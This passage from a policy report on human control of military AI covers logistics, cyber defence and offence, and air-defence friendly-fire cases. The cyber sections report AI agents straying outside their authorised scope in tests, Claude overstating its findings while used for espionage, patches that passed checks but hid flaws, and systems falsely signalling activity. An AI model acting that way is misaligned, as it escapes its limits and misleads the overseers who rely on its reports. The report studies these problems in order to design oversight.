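| Changing stock records for critical items | Individual approval and frequent physical counts |

Tasks that need approval require more than a signature. Whoever clears an aircraft needs evidence other than the program's own score, such as an inspection of the part. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety assessment was full of errors and had missed the danger, although several organisations had helped prepare and accept it.

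The pressure to make supply vehicles autonomous is strongest when they deliver under fire. A crew that waits for permission on an exposed road may die there, and so may the soldiers waiting for ammunition. Removing the crew also makes driving mistakes less dangerous, so letting the vehicle continue on its own is often faster and safer. Autonomy is therefore easier to justify here than in an attack drone, whose mistakes are just as deadly after it loses its link. Casualty evacuation is the exception because the vehicle carries a patient, who could die in a crash but also if the vehicle had to stop whenever it lost contact.

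Jamming puts more pressure on human control than distance does. The U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics* describes a trial in which an operator in Arizona drove a resupply vehicle from 3,000 miles away. Remote driving works over any distance while the link holds, but if the link is jammed, the vehicle must either stop or continue without an operator.

Staff shortages build pressure more slowly, and they also affect work done far from the enemy. DIU gives the Army's dependence on a small group of senior mariners as one reason for wanting uncrewed vessels. According to Military Times, Gardner would control them from his headquarters in Hawaii to save on crews. In *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* (U.S. Army, 2026), the Army's logistics staff deny that autonomy is about replacing soldiers and say that it frees mariners for more complex decisions. A growing fleet could save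 on crews and still give its mariners more time for those decisions. In a fleet with too few people, the saved hours are more likely to go to the most urgent job, which is seldom checking the software.

Maintenance has the same problem. The four services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in 2021 than in 2007, and some maintainers told GAO they were too busy to work on parts that had not broken yet. Service policies also link the number of maintainers to the hours of work, so a program that saves hours could eventually reduce the number of mechanics in a unit. Temporary exemptions let units use the saved hours for repair backlogs instead. If those exemptions end, successful predictions could leave units with fewer people to inspect parts when a prediction is wrong.

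## Whether cyber operations can wait for a person

People usually have days to cancel a wrong order for spare parts. In computer networks, the time available ranges from seconds to years. Malicious software can spread through an office faster than a technician can read the alarm, while a team that wants to break into a foreign ministry can usually choose when to act. Most cyber operations consist of four kinds of task, which compare roughly as follows.

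| Task | How fast events move | What an error costs | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws in one's own software | Hours to months, but less once attackers know of the flaw | A broken program, or a flaw that everyone wrongly thinks is fixed | Usually, by restoring the old version |
| Detecting and isolating intruders | Seconds for software that spreads itself, months for a patient spy | A healthy machine offline, or an intruder still inside | Mostly, by reconnecting the machine |
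| Spying | Days to months | Discovery, lost access, a diplomatic dispute | No, once the other side knows |
| Disrupting an opponent's systems | Months of preparation, then minutes | Damage that may reach hospitals, companies and neutral countries | Rarely by the attacker |

### Finding and repairing flaws

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, held a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether software could find security flaws in programs and write corrections, known as patches, on its own. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the teams could no longer interact with their systems after deploying them.

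In the competition that *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes, the systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Systems lost points if too many of their submissions were wrong.

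The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. On average, a system took 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, counting any successful submission as a task, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report as well as a repair. The teams spent a total of $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. One good system would cost less per flaw, because the seven teams often duplicated each other's work. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers who built the systems.

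Many patches passed the automatic tests and were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues report error rates of 16% for the winner, Team Atlanta, and 21% for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. They also tested two simpler agents themselves, and 38% and 46% of the repairs that passed every automatic check failed expert review. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Others hid the symptom and left the flaw in place, which may be worse than no patch if the owner stops worrying about the flaw.

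The experts' review took about one person-week per agent, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw. Human approval would therefore about double the time to a finished patch, from 45 minutes to an hour and a half. Reviewing unfamiliar weapons software would take longer, and few people can do it. But defenders can seldom install a patch on a ship or aircraft within an hour, so they lose little by letting the agents search for flaws overnight and approving the patches in the morning. If attackers are already using a flaw, defenders can switch off the vulnerable service while someone checks the patch.

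The final also gave a reason to keep people watching the defences themselves. One team's system ran out of memory early on and stopped working. Even Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on one of the Java projects, although it kept signalling that it was running. A commander who relied on such a system might think it was examining a network when it was not.

Since the final, people have rejoined the process. The finalists had found 83 flaws in real software by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and DARPA tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, used several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably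 have missed it. In this work, machines have the advantage in searching, and a person can usually judge what they find.

### Detecting and isolating intruders

A person may be far too slow to respond to a cyberattack. NotPetya, malware that the US and British governments blame on Russia's military, struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. If malware starts on one machine and the number infected doubles every ten seconds, a program that reacts in ten seconds faces two infected machines, while a technician who reacts in two minutes faces about 4,000.

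Other intruders move slowly on purpose. The Chinese-linked group Volt Typhoon hides by using a network's ordinary tools, and US agencies said in 2024 that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Officials Detail Cyber Plan to Counter China*, Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of US Cyber Command, said AI would pick out the data that analysts most need to see but would not "entirely take the human out of the loop". Keeping a person involved suits this kind of intrusion, because a day's delay adds little to five years and cutting off the first suspicious computer could warn the spies before defenders have found their other ways in.

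The prototype of Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring software, had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). By October 2026, an Army official put the rate at about 90%. Neither figure includes false alarms, which matter just as much if the software may act by itself. On a network of 100,000 computers, if one in a thousand triggered a false alarm each day, the software would cut off 100 healthy machines. Most would be laptops, and their users would lose an hour or so.

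A mistake also does much more damage when the same software makes it on many machines at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its defensive software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. No AI or attacker was involved, but an enemy who could plant signs of infection on healthy machines might cause similar damage by making the defenders' own program disconnect them.

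Defenders can limit this risk by capping the number of machines a program may isolate before it has to ask someone. A cap low enough to prevent an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused could also let malware like NotPetya spread, so the number should depend on the part of the network. Defenders can also make each disconnection expire after, say, half an hour unless a technician confirms it. Machines disconnected by a false alarm then reconnect automatically, but so do infected machines if the technician doesn't respond in time.

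Brian Hermann, who buys cyber tools for the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks, wants to automate 75% to 80% of defenders' routine work. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work* reports that he would first have people approve each response rule the AI writes, and later let some rules take effect immediately. He doesn't think the department is ready to do that on a large scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the AI. The Army also wants the AI agents in its Project Griffin to respond to threats without someone having to get to a keyboard immediately, but it is still working out which responses to allow, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

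A central team cannot respond to a cyberattack on a drone or vehicle that has lost its radio link. A NATO research group that included Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2018 that such equipment carry its own defensive software agent. The lost link is a strong reason to let the agent act without a person's approval, provided it cannot switch off the brakes or the weapon's safety catch.

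### Spying

The best-documented case of AI in cyber espionage comes from Anthropic, whose Claude model the spies used. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

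People still chose the targets and, at set points, approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding a way in, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, and the review took five to twenty minutes. Across both examples, review added only about 4% to 5% to Claude's working time, provided someone was there when it finished.

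The operators had a practical reason to keep checking, because Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, which would weaken this reason. A state would still want a person to decide whether the information is worth the risk of being detected, since the software cannot take into account what else its government is negotiating at the time.

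Anthropic could see only what its own model did, and no outsider has published a full check of its percentages. But the basic pattern of hours of machine work between short human decisions is plausible and fits espionage well. This pattern would be harder to use against a target that changes every few minutes.

### Disrupting an opponent's systems

An attacker who wants to disable something usually has more time than a defender. In November 2016 US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online media in an operation called Glowing Symphony. The attack was quick, but it followed months of preparation. American officials also argued over whether to tell other countries that it would affect servers on their territory, a dispute that an automated tool would not have shortened.

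#### What NotPetya did outside Ukraine

The NotPetya attackers got into Ukrainian companies through widely used accounting software. The malware made computers unusable, and because it spread by itself, it also reached companies outside Ukraine. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The malware also hit the drug maker Merck, a FedEx subsidiary, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

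NotPetya contained no AI. People decided to release it, but they could then neither choose its victims nor call it back. An AI agent might cause less harm by recognising a hospital and leaving it alone, or more by getting into systems that a simpler program could not. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, shows that designers can limit the harm. It reached about 100,000 computers but did physical damage only where it found particular industrial equipment. Its makers had to know that equipment in detail, which took far more work than writing malware that damages every computer it reaches.

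#### How much of an attack AI can do alone

AISI tests models on "ranges", simulated networks that the models try to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

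The following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The new Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower in three of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. With only 10 attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Companies have released stronger models since.

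People set the goal and gave the model a starting point inside the network, and the model did the rest without approval. The networks were small, and in July 2026 AISI noted that its ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can carry out a long attack on a weak network, but they provide little evidence about attacks on a military one. Failure on a range also does no harm. At six successes in 10, four of every 10 real operations would end partway through, perhaps after alerting the enemy or damaging something by accident.

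In 2026 AI agents under test acted on real systems outside their authorised scope, including in 10 of the 122 runs that AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. Instructions alone are therefore not enough to limit where an agent goes in offensive work. Operators need barriers that the agent cannot bypass or persuade someone to remove, such as a relay that passes its commands only to approved addresses, with a person approving each addition to the list. Operators can stop an agent that runs on their own computers by cutting the connection, but one left inside the enemy's network may keep running, so releasing it calls for nearly as much caution as releasing a self-spreading weapon.

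### What cyber forces let their agents do

US officers mostly say that people still approve the work of AI agents, though the officers use terms such as "in the loop" loosely. Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August it had 17 teams of agents searching the military network every day, DefenseScoop reports. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*.

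In October Eubank said that a human was in the loop for all the agents' work, which covers running, defending and attacking networks. He also said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. If the agents take many actions between check-ins without approval for each, people are on the loop at best. Eubank's statement to AFCEA that humans are "in and on the loop" is probably more accurate.

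A governance board decides whether an agent has done a task well enough to do it unsupervised. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports Eubank's claim that an agent finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, a supervisor who checked the agent once a day would face about three months of human work each time. She could sample it or ask for evidence on the riskiest parts, but could not read it all. The board's decisions about which tasks need a check therefore matter more than the daily meeting. Eubank has said that so far none of the agents has strayed, and that he wants to reduce the guardrails gradually.

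US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations for all the services, is testing different levels of human oversight, but one of its officials said it would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He said planners know about a country's hospitals and schools beforehand and can test whether a model avoids them. Such tests work for a hospital's known systems but less well for a company abroad that shares a supplier with the target, which is roughly how NotPetya reached many of its victims.

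Cyber Command still runs few enough missions that someone at a headquarters could approve each one. It carried out more than 8,000 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), or about 22 a day. But if an agent took 1,000 steps per mission, there would be 22,000 steps a day, too many for people to weigh. Commanders will have to choose the few steps that need a person's decision, as the spies who used Claude did.

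Pressure to go further comes mainly from defenders. In August, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley of Air Forces Cyber warned that AI agents compress months of attackers' work into minutes and seconds, and that defences must move as fast (ExecutiveGov, *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*). Opponents don't need the best American models for this. In a summary of its work, AISI reports that two leading models anyone can download matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hensley's argument applies to defending a network under attack and gives no reason to hurry an attack on someone else. An official quoted in GovCIO's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to 'Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver'* wanted rules of engagement first because the technology will arrive before the policy.

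Britain's National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations, said in 2023 that its work should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Those principles would exclude a weapon like NotPetya, but they do not specify which steps of an operation a person must approve.

### The law on autonomous cyber capabilities

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, Estonia, has sponsored much of the legal research. The centre has NATO accreditation, but its publications are not NATO policy. In 2021 it published *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a collection edited by Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga. Lawyers generally call software autonomous if it carries out a task without real-time input from a person. By that definition NotPetya was autonomous, although it was much simpler than an AI agent.

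No treaty bans such software as a class, so lawyers apply the general rules to it. The best-known statement of those rules for cyberspace is the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts whom the centre invited. In armed conflict, the manual prohibits means of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a military target or limit their effects as the law requires. A weapon that spread as NotPetya did would be hard to defend under that rule, whether or not it used AI.

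The law also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack on learning that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. An officer who has released an agent she cannot monitor or recall is unlikely to learn this, and could not stop the attack if she did. Lawyers disagree over whether good precautions beforehand can compensate for that. They might be enough for a tool that works for thirty seconds on one radar station, but a duty to keep monitoring makes more sense for an agent that may spend a month in a network whose uses change.

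Most cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where other rules apply. In 2020, Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project, examined two of those rules, which require states to respect each other's sovereignty and ban coercive intervention in each other's affairs. He concluded that whether a cyber capability is autonomous usually makes little legal difference, because both rules depend mainly on what the operation does. A state does not escape responsibility because its software chose the server.

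States disagree about which cyber operations violate sovereignty. France regards a cyber operation that penetrates its systems or has effects on its territory as a possible breach of sovereignty. Britain accepts sovereignty as a principle but does not recognise a separate rule against such operations. An agent that strayed into a French ministry's server and changed nothing might therefore break international law in France's view but not in Britain's. According to the *Tallinn Manual* experts, spying is not generally illegal under international law, although the way a state does it may be.

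The legal literature supports letting software act alone more readily on domestic networks, where sovereignty is not in question. It does not require a person to approve each action abroad, but it holds the state responsible for every system the software reaches, so the state has good reason to want to know in advance which systems those will be.

### Active defence on other people's machines

The evidence and the law both support letting a program act on a force's own network before a person approves, because the force can see what the program did, repair the damage and bear the loss itself. The case for acting before approval is weakest when the action affects other people's systems. Active defence, which means acting against an attacker instead of just keeping him out, complicates this division because it can begin on the force's own network and end on someone else's.

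Some active defence takes place entirely within the defender's own network. The Vanguard USA reports that the Army plans to use AI agents to lure intruders away from its most valuable systems, so that they waste their effort elsewhere. A program can do that without a person's approval, since a mistake would mostly waste the defenders' own resources. It can also block traffic at the edge of the network, even traffic from abroad.

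Striking back is riskier because the computer an attack comes from may not belong to the attacker. Volt Typhoon hid behind hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed its malware from hundreds of them. A program that disabled any attacking machine would have cut the routers' owners off from the internet. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency, raised the same objection in 2014, when he told *Wired* that the agency was working on MonsterMind, a system that could strike back automatically. Nobody has publicly confirmed his account.

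Even a planned action with human approval can go wrong. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over internet addresses from a company called No-IP because criminals were using some of them. A technical error then interrupted service for what No-IP said were millions of honest customers. In 2021, by contrast, police from several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a network of infected computers, and about three months later used them to remove the malware from machines around the world. Nobody asked the machines' owners for permission, so the police needed to be very sure that the removal would do no damage.

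The law excuses few mistakes. A state that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, to make the responsible state stop. If it targets the wrong state, it breaks the law itself. It may also plead necessity without knowing who is responsible, but only if an essential interest is in grave and imminent danger and nothing else would work. That last condition is usually not met when software can block the attack at the boundary of the state's own network.

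The best argument for automatic action abroad is that a thief may copy stolen data to a second server within minutes. Once plans for a submarine have left the network, for example, blocking his connection no longer helps. Even then, a person can often decide in advance. If analysts have already identified the thief's server, and lawyers have looked at who owns it and who else uses it, a commander could authorise software to make it unreachable for an hour when files start to arrive there. If the files are going to a server that nobody has examined, the software should cut its own network's connection to that server and alert a person.

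## Whether combat can wait for a person

Cutting a network connection gives a person time to decide what to do next. Combat often doesn't allow this, because an incoming missile keeps approaching while the crew decides. A ship's crew under attack may have only seconds, while the planners of a strike on a factory may have days. The operator of a jammed drone may have time to decide but no way to communicate with it.

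### Fifty seconds to stop a missile

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. Many anti-ship missiles skim the waves, so the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are fairly close. The crew then has to detect the missile, identify it, decide whether to fire, and destroy it far enough away that the wreckage misses the ship.

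Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm the missile's course, the ship's interceptors average 900 metres a second, and they have to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away. The missile reaches that distance after about 43 seconds. An interceptor needs about two seconds to get there, so it must leave by second 41, which gives people 31 seconds to identify the target and decide. If the captain wants time to see whether the first shot worked and then fire a second, they have about 21 seconds.

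A trained officer who has 21 seconds to decide can approve one shot. But if twenty missiles arrive together and she needs ten seconds for each, she will have time to approve shots at only two of them. Against a single missile travelling at 900 metres a second, she would have about two seconds to decide and no chance of a second shot.

Drone swarms are usually slower. At 50 metres a second, a drone takes five minutes to fly 15 kilometres. One officer could check 30 drones in that time, but the last would be arriving as she finished. Three officers could check them all in under two minutes. Extra staff can therefore relieve much of the time pressure from a swarm of slow drones, but they cannot give anyone more time to check a fast missile.

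### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fire by themselves

Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, is the last defence on many US and allied ships. It fires up to 75 rounds a second. In automatic mode it searches for objects closing on the ship, uses their speed and course to determine whether they are threats, and fires at those that are. Its radar tracks both the bullets and the target so it can correct its aim.

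Phalanx has a range of only a kilometre or two, which leaves a person almost no time to approve a shot. Fortune (2024) reported that sailors under fire from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that has attacked ships in the Red Sea, at times had just seconds to decide. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have hit the ship in roughly five seconds.

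The Phalanx gun does not check whether an object is friendly or hostile. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the radar and computer system on US cruisers and many destroyers, controls missiles with a much longer range. Crews write rules in advance about which objects to engage, based on features such as speed, height and direction, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). In three of Aegis's four modes, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that matches the rules unless someone stops it.

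Patriot defends places on land. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that Patriot's radar finds the target, a computer calculates where a missile can meet it, and radio updates correct the missile's course until the missile's own radar takes over. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it will fire unless an operator stops it.

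John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He writes that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a friendly aircraft was unlikely to get in the way. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, and the early guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to manage each step.

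### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

#### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol on the screen indicating that such a missile was coming directly at them. The system sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF)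 signal, a coded challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

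The classification rules were also too broad. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted the rules. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A human decided to fire, but nearly everything the crew knew came from the computer whose output they were supposed to judge.

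#### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could pick a target without firing at it.

In early April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

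The Defense Science Board's public summary says that the system classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley's more detailed account suggests a different fix. Better aircraft identification would not have stopped a launch at an empty point in the sky, but a separate sensor might have shown that nothing was there.

The human step that commanders had added as a safeguard instead became the trigger, because the officer either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

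#### What the inquiries concluded

The British inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including the classification and firing rules, crew training, the IFF failures and air route planning. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

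The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls: the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. It recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to make it possible. The two mistaken shootings made up 18% of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, a high share because there were so few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, so there was only one such shooting for every 20,500 sorties.

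Hawley agreed that the Army had trusted Patriot too readily, but he doubted that putting a person in charge would be enough. He thought a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew was, in practice, fully automatic. He still supported automatic operation when many ballistic missiles attacked at once, because people could not keep up. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence was much clearer in hindsight.

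In response to the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley says getting permission was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

### When people made the decision

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that he made the decision seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had less than a minute to make the final decision. During that time he was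 also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his ship's guns had jammed.

The crew had labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter after receiving a military IFF signal, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport where Flight 655 had taken off. An operator had to move the IFF equipment's search area by hand as the airliner flew away, and may have left it pointing at the airport. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

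Rogers also heard that the aircraft was descending towards him and speeding up, although Aegis had recorded it climbing. The officer who passed him this report could have seen the correct height on his console, but he trusted the sailors who had told him otherwise.

The inquiry attributed the false reports mainly to stress, which can make people see what they expect to see. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), points instead to a change in the aircraft's computer-generated track number. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US jet descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got an accurate report about the jet instead of the airliner. That explains the first error better than stress alone, but not why officers failed to check the report on their own displays.

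Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and he had almost no time to decide.

Another captain, David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because his radar showed it climbing and his ship detected no signals typical of an F-14. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its better radar gave it better information.

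Aegis would not necessarily have made the right decision by itself. Crowe found that the system had worked as designed and noted that it was never meant to identify the type of aircraft. If the crew had set it to fire at any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings, it would have fired at Flight 655 too. A rule that exempted aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor would have spared the airliner, but an attacker could have exploited the exemption.

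#### The USS Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, after the crew mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile. Both aviators ejected safely. A second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing and that sailors on duty did not know. The ship had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

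The Navy's investigation held the captain responsible and found his decision wrong given all the information he had, but it also found software problems in Aegis and IFF failures that affected other ships. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how rushed training and failed equipment led to a rapid series of mistakes. Twenty-one years after the Tornado was shot down, a faulty identification system and an incomplete picture of friendly aircraft still contributed to a shooting.

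The latest case is harder to use as evidence because reports disagree about what shot the aircraft down. Kuwaiti forces downed three US F-15Es on 1 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses. A few days after the shooting, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the consensus blamed a Patriot battery. But Zougla.gr's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. If so, the case is of little use as evidence about automatic air defence.

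People decided to fire at the Tornado, at Flight 655 and from the Gettysburg, so human control does not prevent every mistaken shot. These cases don't show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because investigators seldom examine correct decisions to hold fire. The day before the Vincennes fired at Flight 655, for example, another US cruiser warned away a potentially threatening F-14 without shooting.

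### Drones in Ukraine that lose their link

The weak point of most attack drones in Ukraine is the radio link to the pilot. It often fails near the target, where enemy jammers are closest and buildings or hills block the signal as the drone descends. Onboard guidance can complete this last part of the attack with or without the link. The pilot marks a target on the screen when the drone is perhaps half a kilometre away. The software then stores what the marked patch looks like, finds the best match in each new video frame, and steers towards it.

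People still choose the target in this kind of attack. According to CSIS, a typical strike involves three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack.

At 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last half-kilometre in 20 seconds. An artillery shell fired at a target 15 kilometres away is in the air for longer than that, and nobody can call it back either. Unlike a shell, the drone might switch to another vehicle if it lost sight of its target. Designers can limit this risk by making the drone abort if the match with its target becomes poor, or if the target disappears for more than a second or two.

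#### Hit rates

In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. The following month, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

A force needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15% hit rate and fewer than one and a half at 75%. Watling and Reynolds' figures imply that about 30% of drones reach the target, and starting from that rate, the improvement would be two and a half times instead of five. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and results vary with weather, jamming and the pilot's skill. Even the smaller improvement would save many drones and a lot of pilots' time.

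Both estimates measure only whether drones reached their targets, so they are evidence for automatic guidance but not for automatic target selection. A force can gain most of this improvement while people still choose every target.

#### Drones that choose their own targets

Automatic target selection helps mainly when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found anything to attack. The evidence on how often drones select their own targets is poor. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that performs the whole mission by itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. But the same paper says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

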